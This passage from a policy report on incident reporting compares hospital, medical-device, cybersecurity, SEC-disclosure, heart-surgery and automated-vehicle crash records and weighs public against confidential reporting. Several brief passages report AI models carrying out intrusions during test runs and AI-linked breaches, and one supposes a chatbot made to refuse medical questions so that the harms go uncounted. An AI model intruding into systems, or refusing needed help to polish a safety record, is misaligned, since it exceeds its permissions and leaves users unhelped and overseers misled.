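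The newer data on filing are less favourable to hospitals. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that hospitals had captured 94 events, 15 of which federal or state rules required them to report to an outside body. They reported five of the 15, and because they had already recorded the other ten, a failure to notice those events cannot explain the missing reports. But 15 cases are too few to give a reliable rate, and some hospitals may have misunderstood the rules.

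### Wrong categories and empty fields

Medical device makers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused. They must also report malfunctions that would probably cause death or serious injury if they happened again. The FDA puts the reports in a public database that names the maker.

*Evaluating the impact of the EU Medical Device Regulation* cites an analysis which found that nearly a quarter of device-related deaths in the database were filed under another heading, such as injury or malfunction. This finding alone is not enough to conclude that companies downgrade deaths to protect themselves.

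Evidence on AI devices suggests more caution about assuming that companies misclassify events simply to protect themselves, because some reports overstated the harm. In *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 1,841 reports without showing it the makers' classifications. The model disagreed with the makers about the type of event in 119 cases. Four human reviewers read the six disagreements that involved a death. They agreed unanimously that one event filed as an injury was a death. A patient had vomited and stopped breathing inside a scanner, where staff could not see her distress because of the camera's position. The reviewers also agreed unanimously that three events filed as deaths were only malfunctions.

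Reporting categories can also be too narrow for an honest company to use. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, point out that an AI product may work well on average but poorly for one group of patients, or get worse as the patient population changes. Neither problem fits the usual idea of a malfunction. If software misses slightly more tumours in one ethnic group, each missed tumour, taken alone, may not look like a software fault.

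Babic and colleagues examined 943 reports about AI devices and found that many lacked basic facts. The date of the event was missing from 32% of them, compared with 21.9% of device reports generally. The location was missing from all of them, though it was also missing from 90.1% of device reports generally. Some companies had tried to find out more. In one report, the maker of a blood glucose monitor wrote that the user had refused to help it investigate.

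Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the AI reports. Babic and colleagues warn that their makers may simply report more diligently.

### Reports that arrive late

Medical device makers generally have 30 days to report an adverse event after they learn of it. A 2025 study in The BMJ covered 4,432,548 reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. According to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, companies filed 71% on time, 4.5% between 31 and 180 days after learning of the event, and 9.1% after more than 180 days. About 600,000 reports, or 13.5%, were therefore late based on their dates. BMJ Group's headline figure of more than 1.2 million late reports also includes 685,094 with missing or invalid dates, some of which may have been on time.

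| Type of event | All reports | Known to be late | Share known to be late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 13,587 | 1,004 | 7.4% |
| Injury | 1,552,268 | 198,051 | 12.8% |
| Malfunction | 2,866,693 | 401,442 | 14.0% |

Companies were late less often in reporting deaths than in reporting other events, perhaps because deaths are harder to overlook. But among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those about high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9% of those about low-risk devices.

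More than half of the late reports came from three manufacturers. BD, which makes infusion pumps, was one of the largest sources. It told MedTech Dive that its late reports came from a review of 2 million old service records after an inspection in March 2020, and that it had not delayed reporting customers' complaints. If so, the inspection led BD to report events that might otherwise have stayed out of the database. A regulator that punished every late report equally would discourage companies from searching their old records.

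Philips may be a worse case. Journalists at the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette and ProPublica found that the company had accumulated thousands of adverse event reports before notifying the FDA. Philips recalled more than 15 million breathing machines in 2021 because their foam was breaking down. The BMJ researchers could not determine why companies reported late, but thought weak enforcement might give the impression that officials would tolerate late reports. They recommended warning letters and suggested that the FDA could publish a list of manufacturers with many late reports.

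### Investigations that leave little in writing

A company that suffers a cyberattack often hires outside investigators to find out how the attackers got in. If customers sue, their lawyers will want to see the investigators' report. Legal privilege, which keeps some communications between lawyers and clients secret, doesn't always protect it. In 2020, a US court ordered the bank Capital One to give its investigators' report to people suing over a data breach.

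Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers often took charge of the response to a cyberattack to keep its findings confidential. Lawyers told investigators not to recommend improvements, limited their contact with the company's staff, and restricted who could read their conclusions.

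When lawyers restrict records of a breach, they can keep the engineers who have to prevent the next attack from learning how the last one happened. The interviews show lawyers restricting records that nobody had planned to publish, but they can't show how many more breaches resulted.

### Warnings about everything

In 2011, the US Securities and Exchange Commission issued guidance on how companies should tell investors about their cybersecurity risks. Companies then began to disclose these risks whether or not they were particularly exposed. This weakened the link between companies' risk statements and later breaches, according to research cited by Allmendinger and colleagues.

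When every company publishes the same warning, investors can no longer use it to tell which companies are riskier. Suppose 20 of 100 companies have poor security. At first, 15 of those 20 warn about cyberattacks, as do 10 of the other 80, so a company that publishes a warning has a 60% chance of having poor security. If all 100 companies later publish the same warning, that chance falls to 20%, the same as for a company picked at random.

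Statements about AI may be following the same pattern. The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, according to figures that Allmendinger and colleagues cite. Some of that rise must reflect wider use of AI, but companies also have a reason to include a general warning, even one that gives investors no idea how likely an incident is. Allmendinger and colleagues cite evidence that share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed the risk. Companies rarely became more specific after an incident. Only 1% of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues studied led to a revision that mentioned the incident itself.

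In 2023, the SEC adopted a rule that requires a company to report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. Some companies filed before they had decided. In January 2024, Microsoft and Hewlett Packard Enterprise reported break-ins under the new section for material incidents, although neither had found its break-in to be material. Filing early protects a company from being accused of hiding something, but investors who see the report in that section may assume that the damage is serious.

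Erik Gerding, the SEC official in charge of company filings, responded in May 2024 by asking companies to report such incidents under a different heading. That was an easy correction. Officials can sort reports they don't need, which makes those easier to deal with than reports that were never filed and can't be recovered.

Despite the early confusion, the rule has made companies' disclosures faster and easier to compare, according to Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*. They want a similar rule for material AI incidents. They found 7,856 filings about AI from November 2022 to September 2025 on the form that companies use for important news. Almost all concerned commercial matters, such as partnerships and financial results. Companies show no sign yet of flooding investors with reports of AI incidents.

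### Surgeons and their sickest patients

An organisation can also improve its published record by avoiding work that is likely to go wrong. The best-known evidence comes from coronary bypass surgery, in which a surgeon routes blood around a blocked artery in the heart. In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate, and from 1992 it named individual surgeons. Pennsylvania published figures for hospitals and surgeons from November 1992.

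The states adjusted the death rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons could still see risks that the data didn't include. Many surgeons also did so few operations that one or two unlucky deaths could make their published results look much worse.

In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) studied older patients across the United States from 1987 to 1994. They used patients' hospital costs and days in hospital during the year before surgery to measure how ill they had been. After New York and Pennsylvania began to publish surgical report cards, these measures fell by 3.74% to 5.30% among bypass patients there relative to those elsewhere. They did not fall among heart-attack patients, whom hospitals generally have to admit, so people with heart disease in the two states had not simply become healthier.

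Dranove and colleagues cite a survey in which 63% of cardiac surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates for bypass surgery because of the published results. In the same research, 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

Publication also had some benefits. More of the sickest heart-attack patients went to teaching hospitals, which may have been better able to treat them. But Dranove and colleagues concluded that, at least in the short run, costs rose and patients' health got worse, especially that of the sickest.

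Earlier studies of New York had found large improvements in care, but Dranove and colleagues objected that those studies examined only patients who had surgery. Suppose 90 patients each have a 2% chance of dying after surgery, and 10 sicker patients each have a 20% chance of dying with surgery and a 40% chance without it. If surgeons operate on all 100, they can expect 3.8 deaths. If they turn away the 10 sicker patients, the death rate among patients who have surgery falls from 3.8% to 2%, but expected deaths among all 100 rise to 5.8.

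*Do Healthcare Report Cards Cause Providers to Select Patients* (Chen and Meinecke, 2012) found no evidence that surgeons chose healthier patients, according to Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012). The paper examined Pennsylvania in the early 1990s, when surgeons already had a reason to improve their future published results but patients could not yet see any. This let it separate surgeons' choice of patients from patients' choice of surgeons. Dranove and colleagues, who did find selection, counted the effect of publication in Pennsylvania from 1993. The two findings could both be correct if surgeons began choosing healthier patients only once the public could see their results.

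Massachusetts also published bypass surgery results, and its experience from 2003 to 2014 was better. Its patients' predicted risk of death, given how ill they were, was at least as high as the national average, but their death rate after adjusting for illness was lower. Evidence that surgeons there avoided risky patients was inconclusive.

In 2006, New York stopped counting some of the highest-risk patients in its public reports on procedures to open blocked arteries. The number of these procedures performed on high-risk patients then rose by 28% in New York, compared with 9% in four other states, according to Pharmacy Times' *Public reporting could decrease surgeries, increase mortality*. Deaths among these patients fell by 24%, compared with 9% in the other states. The researchers concluded that public reporting can discourage doctors from giving life-saving treatment but that a better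 design can reduce this harm, according to Medical Xpress' *Excluding high-risk cardiac patients from public reporting linked to improved outcomes* (2016).

An AI company could improve its published record in a similar way, for example by making its chatbot refuse difficult medical questions. Some refusals would prevent harm. But if a user needed the answer and came to harm without it, the company's incident count would not include that harm.

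### How much of this does publicity cause?

Publication can't explain all of these distortions, because several affected records that the public couldn't see.

| Record | Who sees it? | What might the reporter fear? | What goes wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals' internal reports | Hospital staff | Blame from colleagues or managers | Staff record little of the harm |
| Investigations of cyberattacks | The company and its lawyers | Lawsuits | Investigators write less, and fewer people read it |
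| Device reports | The public | Lawsuits, recalls, penalties | Many reports are late or incomplete |
| Heart-surgery death rates | The public | Loss of reputation and patients | Surgeons may avoid very sick patients |
| Statements about cyber risk | The public | Lawsuits and penalties for leaving something out | Companies warn about everything |

The hospital results are the strongest evidence that publicity does not explain every missing report. Staff recorded only 14% of the harm in their hospitals' internal systems, which outsiders were not meant to read. Pennsylvania keeps hospitals' reports of such events confidential, yet hospitals there had reported only three of the 22 events in the sample. Staff could not have reported events they never recognised, even with a guarantee of confidentiality.

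A published record can be more complete than a private one. Nursing homes failed to report 43% of falls that caused major injury and a hospital stay among residents on Medicare, according to HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*. Medicare uses these reports to publish each home's rate of serious falls, which gave the homes a reason to leave falls out. The homes still reported more than half, a much higher share than in the 2008 hospital sample. The comparison is rough, because a fall that puts someone in hospital is easier to recognise than many other kinds of harm.

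New York's 2006 change comes closest to isolating the effect of publicity. After it, a high-risk patient's death no longer counted against doctors in the published figures, but they could still be sued for malpractice. Their apparent response suggests that publicity alone can change behaviour. The lawyers' control of breach investigations shows the effect of liability, since the investigators' reports were never going to be published.

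Whether an organisation is penalised for disclosing or for withholding matters as much as the size of the penalty. Companies that file with the SEC can be penalised for omissions that mislead investors, so they have a reason to disclose more. A device maker that reports a fault early may face a recall, so it has a reason to wait unless regulators penalise late reports.

### Estimating how many reports are missing

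A regulator can estimate how many events are missing from official reports by comparing them with a second list, such as incidents in the press. Here n1 is the number of official reports, n2 is the number of events on the press list, m is the number on both lists, and N is the unknown total number of events.

Suppose that journalists are equally likely to find an event whether or not the company reported it. The share of press events that also appear in the official list (m/n2) should then be about the same as the share of all events that companies reported (n1/N). Rearranging gives the estimate:

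**N = n1 × n2 / m**

If there are 40 official reports and 30 events in the press, and 12 events are on both lists, the estimated total, N, is 40 × 30 / 12 = 100. Companies therefore reported about 40% of events. The two lists together contain 58 events, so about 42 would be on neither. With numbers this small, chance could change the estimate a lot, and the plausible range is roughly 65 to 130 events.

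The estimate is too low if some events are so notorious that they tend to appear on both lists. Suppose there are really 100 events, of which 20 are notorious and 80 are quiet:

| | Notorious | Quiet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Officially reported | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| In the press | 14 | 16 | 30 |
| On both lists | 14 | 4 | 18 |

The formula now gives 40 × 30 / 18, or about 67 events, which would mean that companies reported 60% of events when they reported only 40%. Estimating each group separately gives the correct totals in this example, 20 notorious events and 80 quiet ones. In practice, an analyst would have to guess in advance which events were likely to attract attention, perhaps by sorting them by severity.

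Records of AI incidents are likely to have this bias. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, warn that the AI Incident Database, which relies on media coverage, contains too many high-profile cases and too few minor ones. They compared its 75 incidents involving automated vehicles with the collision reports that California requires. Such comparisons are possible only where the law requires companies to report.

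Other errors make the estimate too high. If reports lack dates and places, an analyst may not notice that two records describe the same event. In the first example, overlooking four of the 12 matches would raise the estimate from 100 events to 150. The press may also cover events that companies had no duty to report. For example, an analyst who counted the Hugging Face breach as missing from California's files would wrongly fault OpenAI, because the state interpreted its law as not requiring a report.

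Publishing the official reports can also distort the estimate, because journalists can copy them. In the first example, if journalists added ten events that they knew about only from the official reports, the press list would grow to 40 events and the overlap to 22. The estimate would fall to about 73, even though no company had become more honest. To avoid this, analysts would have to count only the events that journalists found independently. The overlap would also grow if a company filed a report only because a journalist had called.

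A reporting rate for one kind of event may be badly wrong for another. German authorities recorded 184 deaths linked to medical devices between 2005 and 2015, or about 17 a year. According to an Australian estimate, officials receive reports of about 0.5% of adverse events involving devices. Applying that rate to the German deaths would imply more than 3,000 a year. *Evaluating the impact of the EU Medical Device Regulation* makes this calculation but cautions that it probably overstates the true number, because deaths are more likely than other events to be reported.

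### Other signs that a record is incomplete

Regulators can ask who found each failure first. If customers, victims or journalists keep finding failures before a company does, its monitoring is probably poor. If they reveal failures the company already knew about, it may be holding back reports. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic was the first to announce its models' three intrusions, but a victim or journalists were the first to reveal the attack on Hugging Face, Meta's intrusion and the wiki incident. Who revealed a failure first is weak evidence of who detected it first, because the company may have known and not announced it, as OpenAI reportedly did with the wiki incident.

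Delays are another clue, but regulators need to measure two of them. A long delay before a company discovers an incident suggests weak monitoring, while a long delay between discovery and the report suggests slow or reluctant filing. Companies supply the discovery date themselves, so they can make the second delay look shorter by giving a later date, which makes the first look longer. Delays also make recent months look safer than they were, because some incidents haven't been listed yet. Abraham and colleagues found an average delay of 170 days for automated-vehicle incidents in their press-based data. If only half of past incidents were listed within six months, an analyst who finds ten incidents listed six months after a given month should expect that month's total to reach about 20.

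The ratio of near misses to harms can also reveal a problem. A company that reports several injuries and no near misses either had no near misses, which would be unusual, or isn't looking for them. No single ratio is correct, though. Among the reports on AI medical devices that Babic and colleagues studied, there were about ten malfunctions for every injury or death, compared with about three for other devices. The makers of AI devices may be better at reporting small faults, or doctors may be less likely to realise that software contributed to an injury. A sudden change within one company is more informative. If its reported injuries stay level while its near-miss reports disappear, officials should ask why.

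The most reliable check is to take a random sample of cases and look for harm directly, as HHS OIG did in hospitals. This doesn't depend on what companies chose to report or what journalists noticed. AI companies keep records of their systems' activity, so an outside auditor could try something similar, but random samples work badly for rare events. Anthropic found three intrusions in 141,006 test runs. An auditor who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 98% chance of missing all three. To find failures that rare, auditors would need access to all the records and a way to search them for suspicious behaviour.

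## What has public crash reporting done for automated driving?

Public crash reporting has given American regulators a steady supply of cases to investigate and shown outsiders how little most carmakers report. It is harder to tell whether the reporting has made vehicles safer, because there is no earlier crash count to compare with the new one. NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, received only limited and inconsistent notice of automated-driving crashes before its Standing General Order began in 2021.

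The order has produced one of the longest-running compulsory public records of AI incidents in the United States. The record names the companies, and the order has been in place long enough for them to adapt to it and for officials to loosen its requirements.

### Which crashes companies must report

NHTSA served the order on 108 companies on June 29, 2021. They included carmakers and firms in robotics, electronics, ride-hailing and software, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). By May 2026, the list of companies subject to the order had 106 names. The order does not require drivers or unlisted companies to report crashes.

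The order covers two kinds of technology. A "Level 2" driver-assistance system, such as Ford's BlueCruise, steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. An automated driving system, such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, does all the driving in at least some conditions. The order also covers prototypes on public roads.

A company must report a crash only if the system was on during the crash or at some point in the 30 seconds before it. NHTSA chose this window because control takes time to pass between car and driver, and drivers may be confused about which of them is driving. Without it, a crash in which the system handed back control two seconds before impact would not appear in the record. An attempt to switch the system on also counts, even if the system did not turn on.

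NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current triggers and deadlines:

| Result of the crash | Driver-assistance system | Automated driving system |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an inflated airbag, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | 5 days | 5 days |
| A tow-away, with none of the above | No report | 5 days |
| Other property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | No report | 15th of the next month |
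| Lesser damage, if the vehicle hit something or no other vehicle was involved | No report | 15th of the next month |
| Lesser damage, if another vehicle hit it | No report | No report |

Most of these triggers, such as an airbag inflating, take little judgement to apply. A developer reporting under California's AI law, by contrast, may have to decide whether a model's deception "materially" raised the risk of a catastrophe. The deadline for reporting a crash runs from the day the company hears of it, even if it has not confirmed what happened. The maximum penalty is $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations, compared with $1 million per violation under California's AI law.

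Companies can comply at modest cost. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) estimates that they will submit 9,574 reports and updates a year and spend two hours on each, including 20 minutes of a lawyer's time. The labour would cost the whole industry about $2.4 million a year. That excludes the cost of any lawsuits or lost sales that follow from a report, which is most likely to make a company guarded about what it discloses. For three-quarters of the reports, NHTSA expects an analyst's first review to take about 15 minutes.

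### What changed in 2025

In late 2024, Reuters reported that one of the president-elect's transition teams had recommended scrapping the crash-reporting order. NHTSA kept the order but relaxed its requirements from June 2025.

The most visible change extended the deadline for reporting the worst crashes from one day to five. NHTSA said the old deadline forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, while its own follow-up often didn't begin for several days. Most companies also contacted the agency directly about especially serious crashes. If NHTSA's account is right, the extra four days hindered investigators little.

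Other changes removed information. Carmakers no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash whose only serious consequence was a tow-away. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) criticised this change and the new version's failure to address underreporting by companies. Operators of automated vehicles also stopped reporting minor damage from another vehicle hitting theirs. Either change could reduce the number of reports without preventing a crash, so comparisons of totals from before and after June 2025 need to account for both.

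NHTSA also dropped the monthly report that companies had to file even when they had nothing to disclose. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) lists this among the ways the amendment eased the rules. The change reduced paperwork, but it also made it harder to tell whether a company that files nothing had no crashes to report or ignored one. Previously, a company that ignored a crash had to state in writing that it had nothing to report.

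The agency made a similar tradeoff when it stopped requiring a carmaker and its software supplier to report the same crash separately. It said the duplicates had little investigative value and sometimes caused confusion. But independent reporting by both companies can reveal a crash that one missed or a detail it left out. Regulators also need overlapping reports to estimate how many crashes neither company reported.

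In 2026, NHTSA asked the White House budget office to approve the reporting requirement for three more years. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) records that most of the 14 public comments supported this, though many also asked for changes. The agency refused to make companies report mileage or near misses, to add independent checks of their reports, or to exempt driver-assistance systems. It plans to turn the order, which lasts only until April 2028, into a permanent regulation.

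### Investigations and the case against Cruise

The order makes companies accountable to NHTSA in Bovens's sense, because the agency can read a report, question the company and open an investigation that may end in a recall. NHTSA calls the reports a primary source of information about possible defects, and says those on driver assistance have informed "numerous" investigations. It is hard to judge how many of these depended on the reports, because NHTSA made the statement while defending the programme, did not name the investigations, and also learns of crashes from drivers' complaints and the press.

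The case of Cruise, the robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, shows more clearly what the agency can do when a report is incomplete. On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run vehicle struck a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but hit the pedestrian, who fell underneath it. The car stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet.

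According to NHTSA's September 2024 *Consent Order* with Cruise, the company gave the agency a video on October 3 that covered the events before, during and after the crash. Cruise filed its first report later that day and its second on October 11, and neither mentioned the dragging. It first described the dragging in an update on November 3. NHTSA asserted that Cruise had known about it when it filed the first two reports. The one-day deadline can't explain the omission, because Cruise had eight more days before the second report.

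The agency already had the video, so the omission was more likely to mislead people who had only the written account. The first two reports described a collision that another driver started and a robotaxi failed to avoid. They left out what the car did next, which reflected most clearly on Cruise's software.

Cruise paid $1.5 million and agreed to plan how it would improve its reporting, including how it would describe the role its software played. A review of its earlier reports found four more that needed extra detail, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. For two years, the company also had to report regularly to NHTSA on its vehicles and mileage by postcode, software updates, traffic violations and its own safety benchmarks. This was much more than any company has to report under the general order.

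Cruise had faced heavier consequences long before the penalty. California revoked its permit to carry passengers without a driver, the company suspended driverless operations nationwide, and a month after the crash it recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, according to Fortune (2024). The written reports did little to bring this about, because for most of that month they did not contain the most important fact.

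The case is still good evidence that regulators can use a reporting duty to punish a misleading account if they have something to check it against. Cruise itself had supplied the video. NHTSA would have much less reason to doubt a company's written narrative if the company sent nothing else and no witness or camera contradicted it.

### How Ford missed two fatal crashes

A company cannot report a crash it has not heard about. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, examined this problem after two crashes in early 2024 that killed three people in total. In each crash, a Ford Mustang Mach-E with BlueCruise switched on ran into stationary traffic at more than 70 miles an hour.

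NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) explains why Ford took about two weeks to learn of the crash in San Antonio and a month to learn of the one in Philadelphia. Ford's cars sent the company data on how drivers used BlueCruise, but the data did not show whether an airbag had inflated. In Philadelphia, the car's emergency system called 911, but the crash data that reached Ford did not show whether BlueCruise was on, the fact that made the crash reportable.

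The NTSB then used NHTSA's public files to see how Ford usually learned of driver-assistance crashes. Ford submitted 35 reports on these crashes from July 2021 to December 2025.

| How Ford learned of the crash | Reports |
|---|---|
| From the driver or the driver's representative | 16 |
| From a complaint to NHTSA | 2 |
| From data sent by the vehicle | 2 |
| From NTSB | 1 |
| From a search of social media | 1 |
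| From another developer | 1 |
| From its own test operation | 1 |
| Not clear from the file | 11 |

Only two reports were attributed to vehicle data, and one of them records that the driver had told Ford about the crash. Ford therefore depended heavily on its customers to learn about crashes, and some of them may not know that their driver-assistance system is relevant, or may prefer not to mention it.

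Tesla submitted 2,439 reports over the same period, about 85% of the total. It learned of 83% of those crashes from data that its cars transmitted. Nine other carmakers reported fewer than ten incidents each. NTSB thought the gap was too large to be explained only by differences in how widely the companies' systems are used or how often they crash. A separate study of nine large carmakers, which did not include Tesla, found that 54% of their 2023 models could centre themselves in a lane. Many cars from other companies could therefore have had reportable crashes. NTSB concluded that NHTSA's database probably does not show the full extent of crashes involving driver assistance.

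This is probably the best argument in the record for public release. NTSB could find the weakness because the files include each company's name and how it learned of each crash. An aggregate summary would have shown roughly 2,870 crashes over four and a half years, but not that one company had filed most of the reports.

### Does the rule reward companies that don't look?

NHTSA says its definition of "notice" is already broad. It covers information from any source and in any form, including media reports, lawsuits and unverified allegations, so a company can't ignore a crash merely because its cars sent no data. But a company has notice only once information reaches it, and the order doesn't require companies to collect crash data.

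If Ford's cars started transmitting airbag data, Ford would probably report more crashes even if its cars became no more dangerous. Consumer Reports (2026) would require only carmakers that can already monitor their vehicles to identify crashes. The NTSB went further and recommended that NHTSA require new cars with driver assistance to notify the manufacturer of any reportable crash.

The technology for this is already common. At least 16 carmakers offer free automatic crash notification on some American models, and the European Union has required it in new types of car since 2018. Some owners might object to sending more data to the manufacturer, but the extra data could be limited to whether an airbag inflated and whether the driving system had been on.

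NHTSA kept its definition in May 2026, arguing that it reviews police reports, press coverage and complaints to check that companies are reporting what they should. It can learn from those sources that a crash happened, but often not whether the driving system was on. In the two BlueCruise crashes, neither the police nor NTSB could have determined this without Ford's help. A police report describing an ordinary rear-end collision would give NHTSA no particular reason to ask the company.

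There is no evidence that Ford designed its data collection to avoid the reporting duty. NTSB found that Ford had built it for other purposes, and Ford told NHTSA about the two crashes once it learned of them. But readers of the public file couldn't tell whether a gap in detection was innocent or deliberate, and hospitals' failure to record most of the harm to their patients suggests that innocent gaps can be very large.

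### What the public files leave out

A company that wants NHTSA to withhold the software version, the operating conditions or the narrative must justify its request. For the narrative, it must also mark the particular words it wants to hide. NHTSA then withholds the information until its chief counsel decides on the request.

When a car with driver assistance runs into a parked lorry, the public file might give the make, the month and the type of road, and note that the airbags inflated. If the company has claimed all three exemptions in full, readers can't tell whether the driver was using the system on a road it was never meant for, or whether the car was running new software. Researchers therefore can't compare crashes before and after an update to see whether it fixed a braking fault.

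NHTSA sees the unredacted reports, so these redactions do not stop it from finding a defect, but they make it harder for others to hold companies accountable. The agency says the law bars it from sharing the redacted text even with state governments, so officials who decide which robotaxis may use their roads see only the public version unless the company tells them more.

Consumer Reports accepts that some technical details may be trade secrets but thinks the account of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential. That seems right for most of what a crash narrative contains, because other drivers, passengers and the police saw what the car did, and a competitor would learn little from it. The case for disclosing the software version is less clear, but a version number alone reveals very little about how the software works. A company's lawyers may redact everything the rules allow,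 so a confidentiality claim doesn't necessarily mean the company is hiding a fault, though the public loses the same information either way.

### Why the counts can't rank companies

In May 2026, NHTSA told commenters that its crash-reporting order is an early-warning system, "not currently a program" for comparing technologies. The order collects no mileage, and the figures for Tesla and Ford show how much this limits what readers can conclude from the reports.

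Tesla filed about 70 times as many reports as Ford. If Tesla's drivers used their system for 20 times as many miles and Tesla detected 90% of its reportable crashes, its 2,439 reports would represent about 2,710 crashes. An equally safe Ford system would then have had about 136 crashes, and Ford's 35 reports would cover only a quarter of them. But the same figures would also fit a Ford system that crashed about a quarter as often per mile as Tesla's, with Ford detecting every crash. Mileage data alone could not show which explanation was true, though it would show how far apart the two were.

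Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. NHTSA expects about 3,700 new reports a year on driver-assistance crashes, which it says is consistent with what it has received under the revised rules. That is nearly six times the annual average implied by NTSB's count up to December 2025. Wider use of these systems could account for some of the difference, and the two agencies may have counted differently, so the higher figure does not show that driver assistance became six times as dangerous.

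Robotaxis are easier to compare because their operators monitor them closely and should detect nearly every crash. The main missing figure is how far they drive. Waymo publishes its own driverless mileage, so readers can combine it with NHTSA's crash files to calculate a rate. The difference this makes is easiest to see with invented figures for a robotaxi company that is growing quickly:

| | First year | Second year |
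|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 10 million | 40 million |
| Reported crashes | 60 | 160 |
| Crashes per million miles | 6 | 4 |

A newspaper that used only the crash file could accurately report that the company's crashes had nearly tripled, but it would miss that the risk per mile had fallen by a third, which passengers would care about more.

Even a correct crash rate for robotaxis can mislead if it is compared with the wrong figures for human drivers. Robotaxi companies must report many minor bumps that human drivers would never report to the police, so comparing all their reports with police figures would make robotaxis look too dangerous. Comparing only crashes that inflated an airbag or injured someone avoids much of this problem. The roads should also be similar, because the risks per mile differ between quiet suburban streets and city centres.

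NHTSA says it can ask for mileage when it investigates a company, and that collecting it from every company would increase the burden. That position is reasonable for an agency looking for defects one crash at a time, but much less satisfactory for a passenger choosing a robotaxi or a city deciding whether to welcome one. The burden can't be prohibitive for robotaxi operators, since Cruise agreed to supply its mileage by postcode and Waymo voluntarily publishes its total. It may be greater for carmakers whose customers own the vehicles. In 2017 NTSB recommended that manufacturers report the miles driven with these systems on, and in 2026 it closed the recommendation because NHTSA had not acceptably met it.

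### California's count of human takeovers

California required companies testing automated vehicles to report each year how many miles they had driven and how often the system had failed or a human driver had needed to take over for safety. Readers could calculate a rate from these disengagement reports, but the companies decided which takeovers counted.

Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 test miles, and each company's drivers take over from the automated system 200 times. One company reports all 200 takeovers. The other replays each one in a simulator, concludes that the car would have driven safely without the takeover in 180 cases, and reports the remaining 20. The second company appears ten times as good, although its drivers intervened just as often. It may have been honest, since many takeovers are unnecessary, but nobody outside the company can check the simulations.

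The measure could also discourage caution, because a test driver who knows that managers want a low count may wait longer before taking the wheel. A company could also improve its figures by testing on easier roads. The federal reporting triggers are harder to influence in these ways, because a crash leaves damage and usually involves someone outside the company.

California has moved to replace the count of necessary takeovers with reports on more specific events, such as system failures and vehicles that get stuck in the road. These events are easier to define, and they include problems that would not appear in crash records.

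On July 8, 2026, NHTSA warned developers of driverless vehicles that it had found "a clear pattern" of their cars interfering with police and other emergency crews, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares and traffic cones. A patient could die because a robotaxi delayed an ambulance for five minutes, but NHTSA's crash-reporting order would not require the company to report the delay unless there was a crash.

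The agency found the pattern anyway, so other sources can partly fill the gap. Less than two months earlier, it had declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra work involved. Requiring a report of every sudden stop could overwhelm analysts with trivial events, but requiring one each time a driverless car blocked an emergency vehicle would be far narrower, and the fire crew could confirm whether each report was true.

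## Would confidential reporting reveal more than public reporting?

Confidential reporting probably reveals more near misses and honest mistakes than public reporting does, but outsiders then depend on whoever holds the reports. The best example of its success is American aviation, where pilots, mechanics and others have sent NASA more than 2.3 million confidential reports since 1976, mostly about events that a crash database would miss. But the FDA kept millions of medical device reports out of its public database, so surgeons could not see how often some of their instruments had failed.

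### How American pilots report their own mistakes

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Investigators found that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts.

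The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975 and promised not to use reports against the people who sent them. According to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, people in aviation still had misgivings because the agency collecting the reports could also punish them. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which does not license or discipline pilots, to collect the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

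NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describe what happens to a report:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else sends NASA a form that describes what happened. A strip on the form holds the sender's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. If it describes a continuing hazard, they can send an alert, without names, to an organisation that can fix it.
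3. Analysts group reports about the same event and choose some for closer study. They may phone the sender with questions.
4. NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the sender as proof of filing, and keeps no copy. It removes details that could identify people and destroys the original report.
5. The reports chosen for closer study enter a public database. NASA also prints excerpts in a monthly newsletter.

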